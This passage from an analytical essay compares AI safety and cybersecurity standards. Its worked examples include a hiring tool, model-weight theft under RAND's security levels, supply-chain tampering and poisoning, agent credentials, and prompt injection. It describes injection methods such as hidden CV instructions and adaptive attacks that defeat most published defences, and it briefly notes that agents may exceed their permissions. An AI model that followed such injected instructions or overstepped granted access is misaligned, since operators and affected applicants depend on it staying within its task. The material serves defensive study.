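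Khlaaf would keep threat modelling as one part of a wider safety assessment that treats an attack as one kind of hazard among others. This is fairly close to what Qi and colleagues propose, and the practical difference is where the work begins. An assessor who starts with the people the tool could harm has a chance of finding all three failures, while one who starts with possible attackers will find the hidden text but may never think about the parents.

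Khlaaf's alternative needs numbers nobody has. A safety assessment combines the severity of each hazard with its likelihood. As an illustration, Khlaaf rates biased output from a language model as "critical" in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, meaning between one case in a thousand and one in ten. For a tool that scores 20,000 applicants a year, that would mean biased scores for between 20 and 2,000 people. This range is too wide for a regulator to set a limit, and Khlaaf leaves narrowing it to future research.

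### Whether people can agree on what failure is

Everyone affected by the hidden text, except the applicant who wrote it, would agree that applicants should not set their own scores. People do not agree about the parents, because an employer may sincerely believe that recent experience matters for running a till.

A company cannot avoid this dispute by showing that its product does what the company intended. Khlaaf distinguishes a system requirement, which describes what the makers want the product to do, from a safety requirement, which limits the harm it may cause while doing it. For example, a system requirement might say that a self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross into a lane if this would force another road user to speed up, slow down or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Khlaaf makes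 the same point about efforts to align AI with human values, because a system built with good values can still cause harm that its makers did not foresee.

The driving example also shows that a dispute over values need not rule out a technical standard. Somebody had to choose a number for how much inconvenience to other drivers is acceptable, but engineers could then test for it. For the hiring tool, a legislature or a court could set the acceptable gap in scores, and a standards committee could then write the test.

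*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) offers a reason why security people face this problem less often. The international guide on safety in standards defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so safety depends on what a society will accept. Security is measured against a policy written by the system's owner, who can settle most arguments about it alone. This makes testing simpler but leaves the applicants no say in what counts as a failure.

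The British government has taken its AI institute out of disputes of this kind. When it launched the AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised to explore "social harms like bias and misinformation" as well as the possibility of humans losing control of AI, as Civil Service World reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

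In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said of the institute's staff, "They are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination." He added that they were scientists and should not be politicians. His written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025) pointed to other government programmes that deal with bias, and kept the risk of harm from "the models themselves" within the institute's remit. He also said the new name reflected what the team had always focused on, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 promise. In *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the Independent it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had dropped.

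Kyle is right that laboratory staff have no authority to decide how much bias is acceptable, but the institute also gave up measuring bias when it dropped the subject. Its staff could measure how far a tool's scores for parents fall below those for other applicants, publish the figure, and leave Parliament to decide whether the gap is acceptable.

The US change was similar, though less explicit. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute was to work on risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). On 3 June 2025 the government turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as favouring innovation and said the centre's evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable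 risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department did not announce that it was dropping work on bias, but it did not list public safety or individual rights among the centre's tasks.

The centre has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists almost the same tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the president's wider campaign for the new term.

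The word "security" in these names can mislead. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that "AI security" may mean protecting AI systems from cyber threats or the effects of advanced AI on national security. The British institute's stated priorities mostly concern the second, while the US centre's tasks include both. *The Conscience Fallacy* treats the British renaming as an open move from safety to security in the engineer's sense. That is doubtful, because a criminal who uses AI to commit fraud harms people outside the system, and an engineer who classifies risks by the direction of harm would call that a safety problem.

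### Where a tester can find the failure

The company can find the hidden-text problem in-house. It takes a thousand CVs, adds a hidden instruction to a copy of each, and compares the scores. Any accredited laboratory could repeat the test and should get much the same result.

Some engineering tests go further and examine each part alone, but Khlaaf warns against relying on them for AI. Hardware engineers can estimate how often a switch or sensor will break because parts wear out at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, and it fails every time the same conditions arise. Machine learning adds a further difficulty because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An inspector could therefore read every line of the hiring tool's code and find nothing about parents.

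Testers can detect some of the bias by giving the tool pairs of CVs that differ only in a three-year employment gap. They would still not know how many parents miss out on a job because of the bias. That depends on who applies, how many people the employer interviews, and whether anyone looks below the top of the list.

In the care homes, the tool may work exactly as it did in the company's tests. Khlaaf's remedy is to borrow from self-driving cars the "operational design domain", a written description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. For the hiring tool, the description might cover applications for shop work, written in English, with a manager reading every CV that the tool scores above 60, so hiring carers would fall outside it.

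The description should also specify the manager's role. Khlaaf complains that companies cite a "human in the loop" as proof of safety without explaining what that person does. A manager who interviews whoever the tool ranks highest, without reading the other CVs, does not act as a check on the tool.

General-purpose models have no such description, because people use them for almost anything. Khlaaf concludes that nobody can assess their risks in general and that each intended use needs its own assessment. Aviation regulators work this way, approving a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than approving "vehicles" as a whole. The argument is persuasive for harms like those in the care homes, but it goes too far if applied to every risk. The hidden-text test can be run with little knowledge of the employer, and a model that follows instructions hidden in a CV will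 probably follow them in an invoice too, so it would be wasteful for every employer to discover this separately.

### Whether a fix can be checked and how long it holds

Accidents and attacks also differ in how they change over time. Qi and colleagues observe that accidental risks stay fairly stable once people have identified them, so past data give a reasonable estimate of future failures. Attackers, however, change their methods. An attacker who knows how to cause a failure can also make it happen every time, even if it happens by accident only once in a million times.

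Suppose one honest CV in 100,000 contains a phrase that the hiring tool mistakes for an instruction. With 20,000 applicants a year, the company should expect one wrong score every five years, and it might reasonably ignore the problem. Then an applicant discovers the phrase and posts it online. If 400 people use it the next year, the tool will produce 400 wrong scores. A test on a random sample of old CVs would almost certainly have missed the flaw, so the company needs testers who look for the worst case.

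The repair may not last either. Even if the company stripped out white text and its testers confirmed that white text no longer worked, applicants could try tiny letters or hide the instruction in the file's description. Lin and colleagues warn that a patch can introduce a new vulnerability, including a subtler way round the defence.

If the company retrains the tool and closes the gap in parents' scores, nobody will be trying to reopen it, as an attacker would. The repair may still wear off as the applicants or the training data change, so the company has to repeat its measurements, perhaps once a year and after every new version. But the repair for bias may well outlast the repair for the attack. This counts against the idea that standards suit attacks better than harms from design. A standard for bias is harder to agree on, but it may need revising less often.

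*The Conscience Fallacy* argues that safety work can stop once society tolerates the remaining risk, while security work against an adaptive adversary has no natural end. This is sound as a general rule, but the time between repairs varies enormously. The Data Encryption Standard lasted about twenty years, while a filter for hidden text might last a week.

For the care homes, the fix is to stop using the tool or to train another on evidence about good carers. An inspector can check whether the homes have stopped using the tool by asking what software they use, and that fix lasts as long as someone keeps asking.

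### Whether those who can act bear the cost

The developer of the underlying language model, the company that built the hiring tool, and the employer could each do something about the tool, but each can claim that the problem belongs to another. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, covering attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying who is responsible among developers, deployers and users as future work.

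Commercial pressure helps with the hidden text. An employer who interviews a string of unsuitable people will complain to the vendor or buy another product, so the vendor has a reason to adopt a good standard even if no law requires one. The parents never bought the tool, and they probably don't know why nobody called them. Neither the vendor nor the employer loses money when a capable parent goes unhired, or at least neither notices. A voluntary standard is unlikely to change much here unless discrimination law makes one of them pay.

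The care homes fall between these cases. A home that hires a careless carer may face a claim from a resident's family, but the family would struggle to show that a ranking tool was to blame. The vendor could easily prevent the problem by refusing to sell to care homes, but it would lose a sale each time.

The law may also treat attacks and accidents separately. Qi and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where separate treaties cover accidents and malicious acts, and legal rules and information sharing developed differently for each. The International Atomic Energy Agency has recently suggested that the communities working on these two problems would benefit from working together more. If AI law divides in the same way, a vendor could face strict duties over hidden text and almost none over the parents.

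| Question | Hidden text in a CV | Low scores for parents | Use for hiring carers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off the harm? | An attacker | The designer's choice of data | The deployer's choice of use |
| Can people agree on what failure is? | Yes | Only after a decision about values | Mostly, once the homes define a good carer |
| Where can a tester find it? | In the tool | Partly in the tool, partly in use | In use |
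| How long does a checked fix hold? | Until attackers get round it | Until the data or applicants change | While someone monitors buyers |
| Do those able to act bear the cost? | Largely | Only if the law makes them | In part |
| What to try first | A technical standard with repeated attack tests | A legal limit, then a standard test | Limits on use, in contracts or law |

### The case for borrowing more from cybersecurity

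Sorting risks by cause assumes that people can identify the causes in advance. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, doubt that anyone can do this fully for the most advanced AI and recommend several layers of defence. They describe a US bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961, without being attacked, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process, and three of its four safety mechanisms failed or were already out of action. The fourth, a switch, prevented the explosion.

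Ee and colleagues propose adapting cybersecurity frameworks in three ways. A functional approach lists the activities an organisation must carry out, such as governance and monitoring, and the outcome each should achieve. A lifecycle approach assigns safeguards to each stage of building and running a system, with as many as possible in the early stages. A threat-based approach catalogues attackers' methods. MITRE's existing catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI models, and Ee and colleagues would extend it to attacks that use AI models against other people.

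They then applied the functional and lifecycle approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They found that the commitments could go much further in reviewing a model before release, monitoring it afterwards and responding to incidents. None of these gaps concerns attackers alone, which is good evidence that cybersecurity's methods can reveal problems beyond attacks.

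The hiring tool gives the same impression. A threat-based review would catch only the hidden text, and Ee and colleagues acknowledge that this approach covers only adversaries. A lifecycle review could catch the parents' problem when the company chooses its training data and the care homes' problem when it chooses its customers. A functional review might catch all three if its reviewers are thorough, but Ee and colleagues admit that the functional approach makes it hard to set priorities and to judge whether the activities cover the threats.

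That difficulty is serious because Ee and colleagues recommend starting with the functional approach, which is based on NIST's AI framework. It is the most developed of the three approaches, but also the most like a management standard. A company could have an excellent procedure for monitoring bias and still give parents low scores, just as a firm can hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and lack basic controls. Ee and colleagues see the need for more detail and want a catalogue of AI controls comparable to NIST's Special Publication 800-53, which has about 1,000 controls for cybersecurity.

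The lifecycle approach is probably the best place for a small vendor to begin. It would prompt someone to look at the supermarkets' hiring records before training starts. Leaving out a bad set of records at that stage costs far less than withdrawing a product that employers already use.

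## Applying security standards to theft, tampering and access

Theft of a trained model resembles an ordinary cybersecurity problem more closely than most AI risks do. It requires an attacker, nobody disputes that a stolen model is a failure, and testers can check the defences by trying to steal the model. It is harder to say how long a defence will hold against a hostile government, or who should pay for it.

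Someone stealing an AI model wants its weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, examines what it would take to protect them. It cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (pieces of words) with a finished model. A thief avoids nearly all of the training cost and can run the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

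### Working through the theft of a model

Suppose a company has a new model with two terabytes of weights, and early tests suggest that criminals would find it very useful. The security team wants to know how much protection is enough.

Applying a security standard begins with choosing which asset to protect. RAND chose the weights because they are large and most work with a model does not require reading them directly, so a company can keep them in a few guarded places. An engineer can memorize the model's architecture, its basic design, and much training data is public anyway. With the weights as the asset, RAND's levels focus on copying, so they offer less guidance on an intruder who alters the model or a customer who misuses it through its normal interface.

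The team then considers who might attack. RAND sorts hacking operations into five classes by resources and skill, and defines a security level for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
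| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on data leaving, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, eight independent layers |

RAND lists 38 routes to the weights, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribed employees and, at the extreme, a military takeover. Many are mundane, as when the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch came out. For each route, experts scored how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company. RAND then generally assigned the control against that route to the lowest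 security level meant to stop attackers who could plausibly use it. Eight routes seemed feasible only for the two strongest classes.

A company cannot make up for a weak defense against one route of attack by spending more on another. Encrypting the model weights well does not help if someone has left a second copy on a less secure server.

RAND's security levels match defences to attackers, but RAND leaves others to decide how dangerous a model must be before it needs level 4. Level 3 is the natural target for a company that mainly fears criminal gangs, and it also covers disgruntled employees. It is too low if a foreign intelligence service would want the model. Somebody has to judge how bad a theft would be, and the company saves money by judging that it would be mild.

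One level 4 control takes advantage of the size of the weights by using hardware to cap how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. With a cap of one megabyte per second, two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days to steal, even if the thief used the whole connection. The same connection could carry roughly 170,000 words of the model's answers every second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and no great burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. There is a good case for a cap at a company that mainly sells text, but a weaker one where researchers often move whole models between sites. A cap also won't stop a patient thief unless someone is watching the connection.

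Finally, the company tests its defences. At level 3, RAND recommends using a well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code. The team should also test what a dishonest employee could do. At level 4, the company tries to smuggle out its own weights, by hand and automatically. The result is unusually clear for a test in AI governance, because the weights either got out or didn't. But a failed attempt is weak evidence that the defences would stop attackers who are better than the testers.

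RAND's security levels rest largely on interviews with 32 experts and on documented attacks against other systems. Too few thefts of weights are known to compare firms with and without a given control, as insurers do. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about higher levels. Some thought the level 3 controls would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND describes its lists as benchmarks, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. A company that claims to meet level 3 is therefore relying on its own interpretation of a list, unless an outsider has checked.

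### How later work extended the levels

RAND has since extended its levels beyond model weights to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds five "insight security levels" to be used alongside the original levels, which it calls "weight security levels".

Such know-how is worth stealing because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The know-how is also much harder to guard than a file of weights. A ten-page description of a new training method might be 50 kilobytes, which would pass through the one-megabyte-per-second cap in a twentieth of a second, and an engineer could explain the main idea in conversation.

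Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely on compartments, so that few people know a whole method. Compartments interfere with daily work more than guarding a file does, because researchers can't discuss some of their work with one another. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) try to turn RAND's top security level, level 5, into detailed requirements. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from leading AI companies. They plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. The group wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put level 5 in place within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, focuses on things that take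 years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

Some of the draft's requirements are specific enough for an inspector to check. Traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, each validated to a specified level of a federal standard or higher. Each group of servers with direct access to the weights must be in a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Any transfer that exceeds the limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted physical media.

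Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer rule might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. They are also unsure whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough without government help. Some of the equipment falls short of the draft, which calls for chips that can isolate their own memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host computer's processor to do this. Level 5 is still a plan for future systems, so companies cannot buy it off the shelf.

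### Tampering with software and hardware

An attacker may tamper with a model, or with a product used to build or run it, instead of stealing anything. AI companies depend on code, chips and services from many suppliers, and an attacker who corrupts one supplier's product may reach all of that supplier's customers.

RAND's levels deal with suppliers in increasing detail. At level 1, a company considers whether software comes from a reputable source before using it. At level 3 it keeps an inventory of its software, and at level 4 all of that software must meet level 3 of SLSA, a scheme for tracing how a program was built and from what source code. At level 5 the company writes the software itself or gets it from an extremely reliable source. Thiergart and colleagues add physical inspection of hardware and tests for counterfeit parts.

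One common check for tampering uses a cryptographic hash, a stronger kind of checksum. The developer publishes the model's hash, and customers compare it with the hash of their own copy. A careful developer also signs the hash with a secret key, so that an attacker cannot simply replace it. Hashes suit a technical standard well because every competent tester will get the same answer.

A matching hash shows only that the customer has the file the developer released. If someone tampered with the model before the developer calculated the hash, the altered file will still match. An attacker may also poison the training data. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding that data in a separate area for screening, but no screening method reliably catches poisoning by a skilled attacker.

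### Accounts and permissions for AI agents

Many intruders can log in with someone else's password or key, so they don't need a flaw in the software. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other programs, give companies many more logins and keys to look after.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes shared logins as an old mistake that companies are repeating in their hurry to deploy agents. If an office manager gives an agent her own login to book train tickets, the company's records will show that she made every booking, including any she didn't want, and the agent will also be able to read her email and approve invoices. Another old mistake is giving agents permanent keys, which work for anyone who obtains them. An intruder who copied such keys from LiteLLM's database could have used them until somebody cancelled them.

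Much of the remedy already exists. With OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access, the company could give the agent its own identity and a digital token that works only on the travel site and expires after an hour. An addition called DPoP ties the token to a secret key that the agent holds, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. A tester can verify all of this by trying the token after an hour, presenting it from another machine, using it to open the manager's email, and checking whether the records name the agent.

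*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes tying each agent's short-lived identity to a signature of its current code and model. A company would check the identity and signature whenever the agent did something critical, and could cut off an agent that someone had altered.

Some companies instead have a person approve an agent's requests. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding users with login prompts until they approve one. A standard that required only human approval could therefore make the records look better without making anyone safer.

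Deciding what an agent should be allowed to do is harder. The security principle of least privilege gives each user only the access needed for the job. NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asks how to apply this principle when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Even tight permissions don't prevent all harm. An agent authorized to pay invoices can pay a forged one, and some agents may exceed their limits without any attacker's help.

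NIST's project is at an early stage. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October, and the agency plans fuller publications. Until then, an auditor can test agents against the older identity standards, but those offer little guidance on least privilege for agents.

### What the general AI security documents demand

Other documents are meant to cover the security of AI systems as a whole. Britain's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI sets out 13 principles, from secure design to the safe disposal of data and models. ETSI built its own baseline requirements on the code.

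NIST has been working on a Cyber AI Profile and a set of control overlays. The profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The overlays select and adapt controls from Special Publication 800-53 for particular situations, such as developing a model or running an agent. Thiergart and colleagues also chose the overlay format for their draft, partly because companies that already use NIST's controls can immediately see what is new.

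| Document | Form and date | What a third party could check |
|---|---|---|
| UK code | Voluntary code, January 2025 | Specific provisions, such as publishing hashes; "appropriate" testing is open to argument |
| ETSI baseline | Technical specification in 2025, then European standard EN 304 223 | Much the same, with requirements set out for assessment |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Whether a company has set and pursued its own targets |
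| NIST control overlays | Concept paper, August 2025, with drafts to follow | Individual safeguards, though users set some of the values |
| NIST agent identity work | Concept paper and blog posts, 2026 | Nothing specific to agents yet |

The ETSI standard is probably the most useful of these for a company that wants an outsider to verify its security. The NIST profile is better for planning, because it helps a company see what it has overlooked but doesn't set a common threshold for passing. None of them covers the theft of model weights by a state in as much detail as RAND's higher security levels, so a company with a very capable model would need to meet both a general baseline and a security level for its weights.

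The available evidence of adoption is about older documents. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) noted that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mix of sources, including Special Publication 800-53, ISO/IEC 42001 and RAND's security levels for model weights. This shows that the companies consult these documents, but it does not show that they have put the controls in place. The mix also makes it hard for outsiders to compare the companies.

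Methods for auditing AI companies' security are still immature. The industry, government and civil society leaders who contributed to *AI Security Priorities* ranked protocols for these audits among the ten most important things to develop. The need is real, although the paper discloses that some of its writers work for a company that sells such audits.

### Getting companies to comply

Mitch and colleagues, also at RAND, studied how other US industries get companies to follow security standards. They count seven regimes, though their table lists eight. The regimes cover chemical plants, nuclear power, electricity, health records, payment cards, cloud services and government contractors.

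Companies often didn't follow the security practices they claimed to follow. The US health department at first relied mainly on organisations' own assessments of how they protected patient records. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The Department of Defense also relied on contractors to vouch for their own security. In 2019 its auditors found some without multi-factor login, and the department later required many contractors to undergo independent assessments.

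Outside checks can fail too. Some of the scanners that payment-card companies used for certification missed known vulnerabilities, so firms with serious weaknesses received certificates. The health department's investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose. The chemical regime's cybersecurity guidance went more than ten years without an update before the law behind the regime expired in 2023.

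From these cases, Mitch and colleagues derive four ways of overseeing AI companies:

- **Government-enforced standards.** Congress would pass a law requiring developers of high-risk models to submit security plans, accept inspections and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The most powerful models would also face government penetration tests, in which official hackers try to break in. Penalties could include fines and a halt to training.
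- **Authorisation for federal use.** AI companies that want to sell to federal agencies would need an outside assessment, regular scans and continuing approval. A company could avoid all this by not selling to the government.
- **Industry certification.** A consortium would write the standards, list certified companies in a public register, and remove those that fell short. Companies would join voluntarily.
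- **Voluntary collaboration.** Companies would choose their own practices, while the government shared intelligence and offered help with testing and staff vetting.

Mitch and colleagues expect the first model to achieve the most security and impose the heaviest burden, and the last to achieve the least security and impose the lightest burden. These ratings are reasonable, but they are forecasts about regimes that do not exist. There is little public data on how secure regulated companies in other industries are, so they could not say which existing regimes protect best. They have stronger evidence on how to make companies comply than on how much compliance improves security.

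Their sketch of the government model also shows how quickly a precise rule can become outdated. It places a model in the highest tier if training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. If algorithms kept improving at the pace that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take only an eighth as many in two years. The new model would fall into the middle tier, where the sketch does not require protection against states. A regulator could start with computing power because it is easy to measure, but should add tests of what a model can do.

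### Where the fit with cybersecurity is imperfect

A company that pays for better security may receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and a $300 million programme would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The programme would reduce the company's expected losses by $200 million, which is less than it costs, but would reduce society's expected losses, including the company's, by $2.2 billion.

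These numbers are invented, but chemical safety rules responded to the same problem, which is that a site's owner would not bear all the losses from a disaster. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. Competition makes the problem worse for AI companies, because a developer that slows down to improve security may fall behind one that does not. Companies will probably follow a voluntary standard up to the level that protects their own investment, and governments would have to require or pay for any security beyond that.

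The strongest states may defeat any security a company can afford. In 2024 RAND judged level 5 unachievable and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. Defenders sometimes estimate their safety by what an attacker would have to spend, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a way into a web browser. That overstates the cost to states, which have already built many of their tools and can reuse them for little extra money. A certificate for weight security should therefore state which class of attacker the testers imitated, so that nobody mistakes protection against criminals for protection against an intelligence service.

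Even if the weights are secure, a rival can still copy a model through distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. RAND includes this among its 38 routes, and at level 3 a company limits how many questions one account can ask. A rival with many accounts may still collect enough answers, and a limit strict enough to prevent this would also inconvenience honest customers.

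Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer keep them secret or recall the copies. Users can still check that their copy is unaltered and control who logs in to their own systems, but these measures do not stop someone else from misusing the model. The developer has to decide before release whether the model is too dangerous to publish. A weight-security standard cannot settle that question, because a company could meet level 5 in full and then publish the weights.

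## Setting requirements for attacks that have no complete fix

Prompt injection involves an attacker, as model theft does, and hardly anyone disputes that it is a failure. But nobody knows how to eliminate it completely, so a standard cannot require a complete fix as it can for a database flaw. A risk that involves an attacker is therefore not always suited to the usual security routines.

### Why a database can be repaired and a language model cannot

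The SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM arose because the program joined an outsider's text to its own database command. The repair is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the outsider's text separately. The database parses the command before filling in the blank, so it treats the text as data even if it reads like a command. This works for every possible input, so a standard can require parameterised queries and an inspector can look for them in the code.

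A language model has no such blank. The hiring tool's software joins the developer's instruction ("score this CV") to the CV, and the model receives both as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, also uses a recruitment tool to explain the problem. Developers can put markers round the CV or train the model to prioritise their instructions. Both make attacks harder, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned to follow them only most of the time.

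David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because web developers who know that flaw may expect a similar fix. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that has special permissions and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely to work and less harmful when it does.

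He advises that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A tool that ranks CVs for a manager who will read them anyway might pass this test. A hospital assistant that reads messages from the public and can change prescriptions probably would not. Somebody has to make this judgement before choosing controls, because a standard for the controls is based on the assumption that the product will go ahead.

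Experts anticipated this difficulty before chatbots were in wide use. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a summary of a July 2022 workshop, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) warned that fixing a flaw in a model may require retraining it, which can be expensive and can make the model worse at its ordinary work. They also warned that some flaws may have no fix, and they expected developers to leave systems with known weaknesses online and concentrate on reducing the risk.

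### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026, offers a mathematical argument for the same conclusion. NIST, where Vassilev works, describes the result as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. The paper is mainly about jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its operator's rules, but Vassilev extends the result to AI agents.

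The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement. It begins with an idealised AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. The operator has a policy that allows some prompts and forbids others. A "checker" represents all the guardrails together, and it accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement.

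Vassilev first shows that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. An attacker could take the longest prompt on any supposedly complete list and add harmless text to the front, which would make a forbidden prompt that isn't on the list.

The next step in the argument is to measure a prompt's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but a program that prints a million random letters has to contain more or less all of them. Only a finite number of programs are no longer than some large threshold, say a million bits, and each prints at most one prompt, so infinitely many forbidden prompts must be more complex than the threshold.

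Suppose the checker could confirm this for one forbidden prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker confirms a proof, and then prints that prompt. The program would consist of a fixed set of instructions and the threshold, which takes about 20 bits to write down. For a large enough threshold, the program would be shorter than the threshold, yet it would print a prompt that supposedly no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

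Real systems limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev argues that there are still far too many to test, and gives a second version of the proof for this case.

Vassilev concludes from these theorems that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. This last step is the weakest, because the statement the checker cannot confirm is about a prompt's complexity, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing how complex it is. A filter that blocked everything would be a finite rule that no attack could get past, though it would make the product useless. The conclusion therefore also depends on assuming that the system must keep answering ordinary requests that closely resemble attacks.

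That assumption is realistic. In Vassilev's example, a historian, a cryptography student or a thief could each ask how people break the encryption that banks use. But this is an observation about language that the theorems do not prove. The proof is better treated as support for what testers have found than as conclusive on its own.

Even if one accepts the conclusion in full, it rules out only a promise of complete protection. The proof does not show how to find a successful prompt or estimate how much time or money the search would take, and a prompt that would take a century to find poses little threat. Adding rules can still help, because prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. Limiting a model's powers is also still useful, because a model with no access to the payroll cannot pay anyone, whatever prompt it reads.

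According to NIST, Vassilev aims to make new attacks cost more to find than attackers can afford. The proof cannot show how close any product is to that point, so someone has to measure it.

### How defences hold up when attackers adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails can try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could change their approach. Some defences added instructions to the prompt, some gave the model further training, and others used filters or hidden signals to detect an attack. The attackers included more than 500 people in an online competition and programs that revised their attempts after seeing the results.

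The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

These rates do not predict what an ordinary criminal would achieve, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and sometimes information that a criminal might lack, such as a filter's confidence score. They tested whether each defence could be broken and left the question of what resources that would take to later research. Their results do show that the defences' original tests were too easy.

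For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 32,187 web pages with injections that had appeared on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026, and rewrote the surrounding text to protect privacy. Left unchanged, the injections worked on only a few percent of tasks. When an automated attacker revised them after each failure, the average success rate across the agents tested rose to 78.79%. The lower rate is probably close to what a browsing agent faces from attacks it meets by chance today, and the higher rate is probably close to what it would face from a determined attacker.

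| Defence or system tested | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two defences that add to or mark up the prompt (Nasr and colleagues) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| A model trained to resist injection (Nasr and colleagues) | 2% | 96% |
| Browser agents (Chen and colleagues) | A few percent | 78.79% on average |

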